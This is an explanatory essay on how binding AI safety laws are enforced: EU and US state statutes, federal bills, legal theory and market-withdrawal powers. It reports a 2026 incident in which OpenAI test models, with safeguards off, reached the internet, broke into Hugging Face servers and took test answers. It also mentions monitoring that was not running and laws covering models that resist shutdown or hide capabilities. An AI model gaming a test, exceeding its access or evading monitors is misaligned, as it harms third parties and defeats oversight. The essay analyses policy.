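# How binding AI safety requirements are enforced: exclusion from the market, fines and criminal liability

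## The safety rules in force and the incident that tested them

AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Legislators wrote them to address rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack that no person ordered. The European Union passed the first such law in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have followed. Enforcement means the actions an authority can take against a company that breaks one of these duties. There is little history of enforcement because the laws are new.

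The laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Lawmakers usually define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which a company can estimate before training starts. The company that trains the model is its developer.

### What developers have to do

The American laws mainly require a large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of California's statute, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. The developer must explain how it decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it makes sure its staff carry them out. It must also explain how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to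 run the model, and how it handles risks from models it uses only inside the company.

Developers also have narrower duties beyond the framework. A developer releasing a new model must publish a report on it, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must report the most serious accidents to a state office and, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

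None of these rules sets how safe a model has to be. The developer picks the danger thresholds and the precautions, and the state holds the developer to them. So a developer clearly breaks SB 53 if it departs from its published framework, but probably not if it runs a dangerous experiment that the framework allows. A California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, found no such "kill switch" in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

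### The four laws and their enforcers

The EU AI Act covers far more than frontier models. The strictest duties in its chapter on general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

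The duties fall on the "provider", the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the European market. A provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The requirement for a safety framework comes from a code of practice rather than the Act itself. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

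The European rules also cover a wider range of harms. The three state laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. CSIS found that the EU regime adds infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm, with no threshold of that size.

The Commission enforces the chapter through its AI Office. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. These include the power to demand information, impose fines and order a provider to withdraw a model. The Commission can also fine a provider solely for answering a demand with false information.

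California's law, SB 53, was the first of the three state laws to take effect. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it came into force on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services collects the incident reports but cannot penalise anyone. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

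Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and an amendment that became law in March 2026 brought its text close to California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act applies from 1 January 2027. The Attorney General can sue for penalties, and a new office inside the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules.

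The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This looks stronger than anything in California, but it isn't much of a licence, because the statement names the company, its owners and its contact people, and the provision doesn't have the New York office judge whether the model is safe. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* lists each state's attorney general as the only enforcer, but this omits the New York office's own power to impose a daily penalty, after a hearing, on a developer that fails to file.

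In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. Its law follows the same template but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires both the framework and the audit only from 1 January 2028, although summaries tend to give 2027 as the starting date for most of the law. Incident reporting and a disclosure statement like New York's become mandatory a year earlier.

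| Law | Who it covers | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic-risk models | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties August 2025; enforcement powers August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | Attorney General | January 2026 |
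| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for filings | January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | 72 hours | Attorney General | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier models. A CSIS survey running through June 2026 found only a voluntary federal scheme, under which companies can give the government access to models before release. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft bill, which is still a proposal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require frameworks and six-monthly audits nationwide and impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how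 companies build models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well the models could hack. OpenAI had given them no direct internet access, but it had switched off safeguards used in its commercial products to see the most the models could do. Once online, the models looked for the answers to the test and, according to OpenAI (2026), took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

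*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account from 26 August, describes a break-in that took a few days. On 10 July an agent (a model carrying out a task by itself) found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet. By the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and on 12 July they spread across several groups of machines. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and went public the day after.

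The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found that they had also used accounts on four other online services. Some private test data from Hugging Face ended up in a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, mentioned no deaths or injuries and did not estimate the cost. The known damage was modest for such a wide intrusion, and much of it was the work of cleaning up.

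The August account was less flattering to OpenAI than the July one. An OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

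People disagreed about whom to blame. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing an AI as acting by itself, since people had decided to switch the safeguards off. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University stressed how little human direction the attack had needed. These views are compatible, because OpenAI's staff chose the conditions of the test, but no one has shown that anyone chose Hugging Face as a target. Laws that depend on what a person intended are hard to apply to such a case.

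The authorities moved quickly for a case of this kind. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (News Made Clear, 2026) reports that California sued in November.

All of this happened in testing, before any sale, and that is the most important fact for enforcement. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applies only when a product reaches the market would not have covered it, however strict the rule was. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, also took part, but the copies involved were running inside OpenAI's own test, without the usual safeguards, and were not serving a customer.

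Of the four laws, only California's SB 53 was both in force and enforceable at the time. The Commission's powers would not begin for another few weeks, and New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. As written, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of internal use, and it specifically mentions a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

It is much less clear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in under SB 53. The statute's list of "critical safety incidents" mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the published accounts describe none of these. One item requires no injury and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in might fit, though OpenAI could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not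 deception. The item also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out, but this seems a weak defence here because ExploitGym tested hacking in general, not attacks on OpenAI's own controls. If the incident was reportable, it is also unclear whether the 15 days began in late May, when a team first saw the unauthorised internet access, or in July, when the company understood what had happened.

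Authorities that want to make a developer obey a safety rule have four main tools:

- Market exclusion makes it unlawful to sell or offer a model, or a developer's products generally, in a territory.
- Service denial cuts a developer off from things it needs from others, such as chips, cloud computing, app stores or payment services.
- Fines take money from a developer that has broken a rule, either by a regulator's own decision or through a court.
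- Prosecution puts the company or its managers on trial for a crime, with prison as a possible punishment for individuals.

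## What makes a requirement binding

Legal philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what makes a law binding. Their answers help distinguish the four tools, since people use the word "mandatory" for all of them. A developer told that its safety tests are mandatory doesn't yet know whether skipping them would mean paying a fine or losing access to a market.

### Threats, and the officials who carry them out

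The simplest account treats law as a threat. The English jurist John Austin argued in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) that laws are commands. Someone gives a command when they tell another person what they want done and will harm that person for refusing. Austin called this harm the sanction, and held that having a duty means being exposed to it.

John Austin held that even the smallest chance of the smallest penalty creates a duty, and that a larger or likelier penalty only makes obedience more probable. A rule with no penalty would be only a wish, however sternly the legislature worded it. By this standard, California's $1 million maximum penalty would bind even a very rich developer, though perhaps weakly.

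The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1961), in *General Theory of Law and State*, also treated sanctions as essential to law, but his basic legal rule is addressed to officials. If someone steals, for example, a judge is to punish the thief. The rule is law because it provides for the punishment, whether or not the prospect frightens anyone. Kelsen thought people often obey for other reasons, such as religion or the wish to keep their credit good.

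Critics objected that if sanctions are essential to law, an endless series of rules is needed. A second rule may direct another official to punish a judge who fails to punish a thief, but some rule must come last, and nobody is assigned to punish those who ignore it. Kelsen accepted this and replied that the last rule is still law because it too provides for a sanction. He also noted that an official may have no legal duty to carry out the sanction. Both points fit the American AI laws, which rely heavily on a state attorney general's decision to sue and remain in place if the attorney general decides not to.

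This account also explains why a robber's demand isn't law. A demand for cash at gunpoint meets Austin's definition of a command, but, as Kelsen pointed out, no higher rule has authorised the robber to issue it. A law with that authority stays valid even when a thief escapes, as long as it belongs to a legal system that people generally obey. A law that provides for fines may therefore be valid even if no regulator has yet collected one.

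### Being obliged and having an obligation

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher of law, drew a different lesson from the robber. In "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that the victim "was obliged" to hand over the money but did not have an obligation to. Being obliged is mostly a matter of beliefs and motives: the victim expected serious harm and paid to avoid it. Having an obligation means that a rule applies to you, whether or not you fear punishment. A man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he has fled the country and nobody will catch him.

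The example was aimed at Austin's idea that having a duty means being likely to suffer for breaking it. We can say without contradiction that a man had a duty and was certain to get away with ignoring it, which we couldn't do if Austin were right. Hart's main objection was that defining duty as a prediction of punishment leaves out how courts use rules. A judge treats the breach of a rule as the reason for punishing, not only as a sign that punishment is coming.

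Hart did accept, though, that rules create obligations only where people insist on them and put serious pressure on those who break them, even if that pressure is only disapproval. He also accepted that, in a national legal system, there might be little point in talking about anyone's obligations unless officials generally punished offenders.

Frederick Schauer thought that legal philosophers after Hart had neglected coercion. His book *The Force of Law* (2015) concedes that law without coercion is possible in theory. But according to Greenberg's review, *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016), Schauer held that coercion is everywhere in actual law and central to how people experience it. In Schauer's words, "Law makes us do things we do not want to do" (quoted in *Coercion and the Law*, New Rambler Review). Green (2016), in *The forces of law*, disagreed that law has a single kind of force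 and counted three: imposing duties, using coercion and exercising social power.

Hart and Schauer are mostly answering different questions. Hart explains what a developer's lawyers mean when they conclude that it has a duty to test a model, while Schauer better explains what happens if the developer does not want to. In *The Variety of Laws*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Hart (1961) described both the "bad man", who wants to know only what the courts will do to him, and the "puzzled man", who will do what the law requires once someone explains it. A single AI company can be both. It may willingly publish a safety framework but resist delaying a profitable release.

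### Why an invalid will is not a punishment

Many laws set conditions for legal validity without forbidding anything. England's Wills Act of 1837, for example, requires two witnesses for a valid will. If someone finds only one, the will has no legal effect, which lawyers call nullity, but that person has committed no offence and owes no fine.

A defender of Austin could reply that nullity is itself the threat. People find a second witness to avoid it, just as they refrain from theft to stay out of prison. Hart thought this was a confusion, and his argument goes roughly like this:

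1. A criminal law has two parts that we can tell apart: the conduct it forbids, and the punishment meant to discourage that conduct.
2. We can therefore take away the punishment and keep a rule. "Do not steal" is still a standard that people can follow, even if someone insists that it is no longer law.
3. The rule about witnesses doesn't come apart in this way. If a will with one witness were just as valid as a will with two, there would be no sense in which the law required two.
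4. So nullity is part of the witness rule itself, whereas a punishment is an addition to a rule that makes sense without it.
5. So nullity is not a sanction, and some laws are not orders backed by threats.

Hart compared this to scoring in a game. If a ball that missed the posts counted as much as one that went between them, there would be no scoring rule. The rule isn't meant to prevent kicks that miss, just as contract law can require formalities without trying to stop people from making informal promises. Hart added, as a minor point, that nullity isn't always bad for the person concerned. Someone sued over a contract may be delighted to learn that it doesn't bind them because they were under age.

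Kelsen's theory avoids the argument because it doesn't have to call nullity a punishment. It treats all law as directions to officials, so the witness requirement is only part of one. The full rule would be roughly that if a will has two witnesses, and the executor refuses to pay a legacy it contains, a court is to apply a sanction to the executor. Hart found this theory formidable but thought it distorted what the law is for. Redescribing all the rules of cricket as instructions to the umpire and the scorer would similarly hide how the players use them.

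A stronger reply, which doesn't depend on a general theory of law, is that legislatures sometimes use nullity to discourage something. Suppose a parliament wants to stop loans at 100% interest and makes them void, so that lenders can't recover their money in court. Without the nullity, "do not lend at 100% interest" would still make sense as a standard, so the nullity works as a threat even if it isn't called one.

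I don't think this reply defeats Hart's argument about wills, since Parliament had no objection to people writing informal notes about their property. But it does limit the argument, because invalidity can be a sanction for some rules and not for others. We can tell which by asking whether any standard of conduct would remain without the invalidity.

### Degrees of hard law

Political scientists have tried to describe how "hard" a legal rule is without settling what law is. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three dimensions, each a matter of degree. Obligation is how strongly the rule legally binds those it covers. Precision is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret and apply it.

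The scheme was designed for international agreements, but it also works for AI rules. California's SB 53 imposes strong legal obligations and gives courts a role in applying them, but it is imprecise about how safe a model must be. The European code of practice is more detailed than the EU AI Act but voluntary. Abbott and colleagues similarly classify technical standards as precise rules with little legal obligation.

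An imprecise law can still be strong. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have worked out what this means case by case. A precise rule can also be more lenient than a vague one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers normally go at 50 miles an hour, so a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down but a limit of 55 will not.

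Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask separately whether harder law increases it. The definition also leaves out how strict a rule is. A rule could therefore score highly on all three dimensions even if breaking it had few consequences.

### Three senses of "mandatory"

For a developer that would rather not comply, the important question is what happens if it refuses. "Mandatory" can mean three different things here.

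| Sense of "mandatory" | Example | Position of a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A duty backed by a penalty | Test the model or face a fine | It breaks the law and risks a cost it can try to estimate |
| A condition of market entry | Test the model if you want to sell it here | It breaks no law as long as it stays out of the market |
| A duty whose breach is a crime | Test the model or face prosecution | It commits an offence, and its managers may go to prison |

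Austin had the first sense in mind. Its weakness is that a company may treat the fine as a price and pay it rather than comply.

A condition of market entry is closer to Hart's rule about wills, which sets out how to do something if you wish to do it. The developer can't pay a fixed sum to get around a condition that the authorities enforce well. If it refuses to comply, it loses everything it would have earned in that market, which could be far more than any fine or could be nothing.

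The third sense, like the first, consists of a duty and a sanction, but the sanction is different in kind. A criminal conviction expresses condemnation, and a manager can't pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders. Prosecutors also usually have to prove a state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, which may make this harsher penalty more difficult to impose.

One statute can be binding in several senses. New York's, for example, makes its disclosure statement both a condition of operating in the state and a duty backed by a penalty.

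### Where market exclusion falls

Failing to get pre-market approval, like failing to meet the formal requirements for a will, is not an offence. The developer just doesn't get permission to sell. But if developers could sell their models just as freely without approval, it would be only an optional certificate.

But the comparison is limited, because a will can transfer property only if the law gives it that effect, whereas an AI model works without approval and customers can still pay for it. Approval therefore works as a condition only where there is also an ordinary duty not to sell unapproved models, and the authority can find and stop companies that ignore it. This duty is like the law against theft, since "do not sell without approval" would still make sense as a standard without enforcement.

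It is also a little odd to say that approval gives the developer a power, as the law of wills gives one to someone making a will. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* includes one reading on which Hart's legal powers normally leave their holders better off. A developer with approval is better off than a rival without it, but worse off than when no one needed approval to sell a model. The authority has the clearest power here, because its decision changes what the developer may lawfully do.

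A withdrawal order takes a model off the market after it has gone on sale, and it can be either a sanction or a protective measure. Austin and Kelsen both treat a sanction as a response to disobedience. If an authority orders a model withdrawn because its provider skipped the required safety evaluations, the order is a sanction. It is also external to the duty to evaluate models, which would make sense without it.

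Now suppose that the provider did everything the law required, but researchers then discover that the model can help people make a biological weapon. An order to withdraw the model would protect the public without punishing anyone, although the provider might lose just as much money. Real orders will often both protect and punish, because a provider that skipped the evaluations also can't show that its model is safe. It then helps to ask whether the authority could have made the same order if the provider had complied, and whether the provider can get the order lifted by removing the danger.

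### Three invented cases

A developer in Canada might train a frontier model, use it only for its own research and have no wish to sell anything in the EU. A European rule requiring approval before sale would give this developer no reason to do anything, just as the Wills Act requires nothing of someone who never wants to write a will. A stricter approval standard wouldn't change that. A company that sells many products can be in the same position with a single model, as OpenAI was with the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

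A duty backed by a fine or prison could apply to the Canadian developer, but only if the legislature had authority over the developer and wrote the duty to cover companies that train models without selling them. Kelsen observed that every legal rule is valid only for a certain territory, and often only for certain people. The developer may therefore never have had the duty, unlike Hart's man who fled military service, who had a duty but escaped the punishment.

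In the second case, a statute requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but no law sets a penalty for ignoring it. Austin would call this a wish. Kelsen would not count it as a legal rule by itself, because it doesn't direct any official to apply a sanction. Hart could still count it as a real duty if people treated it as a standard and criticised those who fell short. The EU's duties for general-purpose models were somewhat similar for their first year, before the Commission could enforce them.

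Such a duty can still be useful. It tells a company that wants to obey what to do, and a court hearing a negligence claim might treat the statute as evidence of what a careful developer does. But it isn't mandatory in any of the three senses, and a company that cares only about penalties has little reason to change its plans. Calling the tests mandatory without mentioning this would mislead most readers.

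Finally, suppose that a safety code is voluntary but that no bank or hospital will buy a model from a developer that hasn't signed it. The customers' business is a reward for signing, and Austin did not count rewards as sanctions. The customers also have no legal duty to refuse developers that haven't signed. In Hart's terms, a developer that needs these customers is obliged to sign but has no obligation to.

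This code is a commercial condition of market entry, and it could easily change a developer's behaviour more than a legal duty with a small fine would. Kelsen gives a similar example of a debtor who pays to protect his credit. But the pressure depends on what customers want and what they can see. It won't affect a developer that keeps its model for internal use, and a developer that signs the code and ignores it may lose nothing until its customers find out.

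## Legal powers to keep a model off the market

A law can keep a dangerous model off the market by requiring approval before release, or it can let developers release models without approval and give an authority the power to stop them. Neither the EU nor the United States requires official approval for frontier models, so the debate is mostly about when and how quickly an authority should be able to intervene.

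### Who has to prove what

Under pre-market approval, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough to sell. If the evidence is unclear or the authority is slow, the model stays off the market. When an authority can only intervene after release, it has to show that something is wrong with the model, which stays on sale until it does.

A developer waiting for approval to sell a model loses revenue every week, so it has good reason to hand over its test results quickly. Once the model is on sale, the developer keeps earning money while the authority investigates, and the public bears the risk of any delay.

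An authority that wrongly refuses approval deprives people of a useful model, and most of them will never know what they missed. If it intervenes too late, it may be unable to undo the damage, especially with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, but an authority cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers.

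Suppose that holding a model back for three months would cost $50 million, and that a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage in that time. Holding it back is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%. If evaluators put the chance at 20%, a developer that needed approval would probably not get it. But an authority that had to prove that the damage was more likely than not would lose its case, even though the expected harm of $200 million is four times the cost of waiting. Legislators can avoid this by requiring the authority to prove only a serious risk, since a 20% chance of a disaster is surely a serious risk.

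### How the EU can withdraw a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act lets a provider put a general-purpose model on the market without asking the Commission first. The provider must tell the Commission that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. If something seems wrong, the AI Office can use a series of powers that Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as designed to escalate:

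1. **Information request (Article 91).** The Office can require technical documentation, summaries of the training data and reports on the model.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the information isn't enough, or the Act's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model and even to its source code.
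3. **Structured dialogue.** Before demanding access, and again before requesting any measures, the Office may hold formal talks with the provider about its tests and safeguards.
4. **Binding commitments (Article 93).** If the provider offers to deal with a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.
5. **Measures (Article 93).** The Office can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

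The word "request" is misleading, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

The European Commission's first tool of choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It has held these dialogues since the providers' duties began in August 2025, and plans to use its formal powers where these aren't enough.

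Under this procedure the Commission has the burden of proof, but the AI Office can make its case easier to prove by demanding the provider's own test results and checking them. Authorities investigating secretive companies often can't get the evidence they need. The main weakness is that the procedure has no overall deadline and the model can stay on sale throughout. Evaluations also need people who know how to test frontier models, and Christoph describes the responsible unit as small, with even fewer qualified evaluators available outside it.

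Binding commitments are the obvious way to save time. The Commission already uses them in competition cases, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without the Commission formally finding that it broke the law. But the Commission could accept vague promises to avoid a dispute. A promise to "strengthen safeguards" would be much harder to enforce than a promise to disable a particular capability until outside experts had tested it.

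A provider can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's courts. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

### CE marking for high-risk systems

The same Act does impose a condition of market entry on some other products. It classes certain AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device, as high-risk because of how people use them. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration and applies the CE marking, the symbol also found on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe.

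The marking often doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has assessed the system. For most of the uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. Independent assessors, which EU law calls notified bodies, are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products like medical devices that already need outside assessment under other laws. Self-assessment makes the provider assemble its evidence before the sale, but that evidence doesn't have to convince anyone else until a national authority decides to examine it.

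A general-purpose model doesn't need its own CE marking. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model would have to complete the assessment before selling the tool, even if the model had already been on the market for a year.

The Act originally applied the high-risk duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay them to as late as December 2027, depending on whether technical standards and assessors were ready. The package was still under negotiation in May 2026, according to Christoph, and the text then did not change the August 2026 start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It would also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose provider also built the underlying model, adding to the work of an office already short of staff.

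### The ban that New York dropped

New York nearly adopted a direct prohibition on dangerous releases. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing approval before release, and the Attorney General would have had to sue if she disagreed. Unlike California's law, the bill would still have limited how dangerous a released model could be.

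New York dropped the ban when it rewrote the act to match California's. The change matters most for developers with weak frameworks. If such a developer follows its framework but still releases a very dangerous model, the Attorney General can no longer argue that the release itself broke the act.

### A federal test that no model can fail

Several proposals in Congress would go further than the state laws. The closest to pre-market approval is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply would be barred from releasing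 its model and fined daily if it released the model anyway.

The bill sets no pass mark, so this scheme falls short of a licence. The department would test for problems such as loss of control or deception by the model, and would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found. The bill does not let the department refuse a model that does badly. A developer that had cooperated fully could release its model on the same day it received an alarming report.

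The bill also gives the department 90 days to set up the programme but sets no deadline for finishing a test. A developer might argue that it complies as soon as it has joined and supplied what the department asked for. If the department disagreed and insisted on finishing the test first, it could delay a release for months without having to find the model unsafe.

Hawley and Blumenthal intended the programme partly to gather evidence for later laws. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. The bill is therefore better understood as a step towards an approval scheme than as an approval scheme.

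### Emergency orders

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who had circulated their much longer draft in June, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors in July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and the thresholds for harm are the same as in the state laws: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

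The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could in principle have applied to the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. The case probably would not have met the threshold, since the known damage was far below $1 billion, although the Secretary would have been judging what the model might do next.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If the developer waits until day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final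 order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, making a new finding on the current facts each time.

At the hearing, the government has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". This is a weak safeguard for the developer because the Secretary both issues the order and rules on the challenge to it. The developer can't go to court until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington would then decide whether that order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and defending the order on those terms is much easier for the government than persuading a judge that the model is dangerous. So for up to 45 days, a model under a provisional order is in much the same position as one waiting for approval.

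The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to assess whether their precautions keep catastrophic risk below a model's expected benefits. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. If the problem were serious but not imminent, the evaluator would recommend corrections and the developer would have to describe in writing what it will do about them, but the bill does not expressly require the developer to adopt them.

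The FRONTIER Act would also bar any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The provision responds to the administration's use of export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. But an agency that gave a different reason for restricting a model, such as keeping a sensitive technology from a foreign government, might argue that the bar didn't apply to it.

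The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to switch off a model or cut off its users. Developers would have to maintain the technical means to do so. The Secretary would act through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

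*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes emergency action against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred. But the incident can be much smaller than under the FRONTIER Act. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage is enough if the developer didn't intend the model's conduct. If a model resists a lawful shutdown or hides a capability from its monitors, that counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

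The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The exclusion would make sense for a test that stayed within its bounds, because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI could have argued that it also covered the Hugging Face break-in, since the models were taking a test, but the argument would probably have failed for the attack itself, which took place on another company's servers. Lieu said that the break-in showed the need for mandatory safeguards, but the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role.

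A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. Silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, which is surprising given that the FRONTIER Act requires the government to justify itself again every 90 days.

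### Making the government persuade a judge

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the final decision to a judge rather than to officials. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes a power to block a model's release or use only if the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the thresholds for harm match the FRONTIER Act's. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model, and only the court could do so.

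The draft grew out of a policy paper that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which offered legislators a range of options, some considerably stronger than those in the draft. These could have let an agency stop a developer from releasing further models because the developer had skipped a required evaluation, or because its evaluator hadn't had enough time or access. That would have worked partly like pre-market approval, since the agency could have blocked a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The October draft, as CNA describes it, allows blocking only for imminent risk.

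There is a reasonable case for using a judge. Officials may want to favour one company or punish another, and a model's developer could lose billions of dollars before anyone reviewed their decision. For this reason, Anthropic suggested in the June paper that courts should enforce the rules, and that an agency should act only on a list of specific violations, not on its own view of the risk. Anthropic has an interest here, because the law would cover it and the government had recently forced its models offline. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a good reason to check what drawbacks the protection would have.

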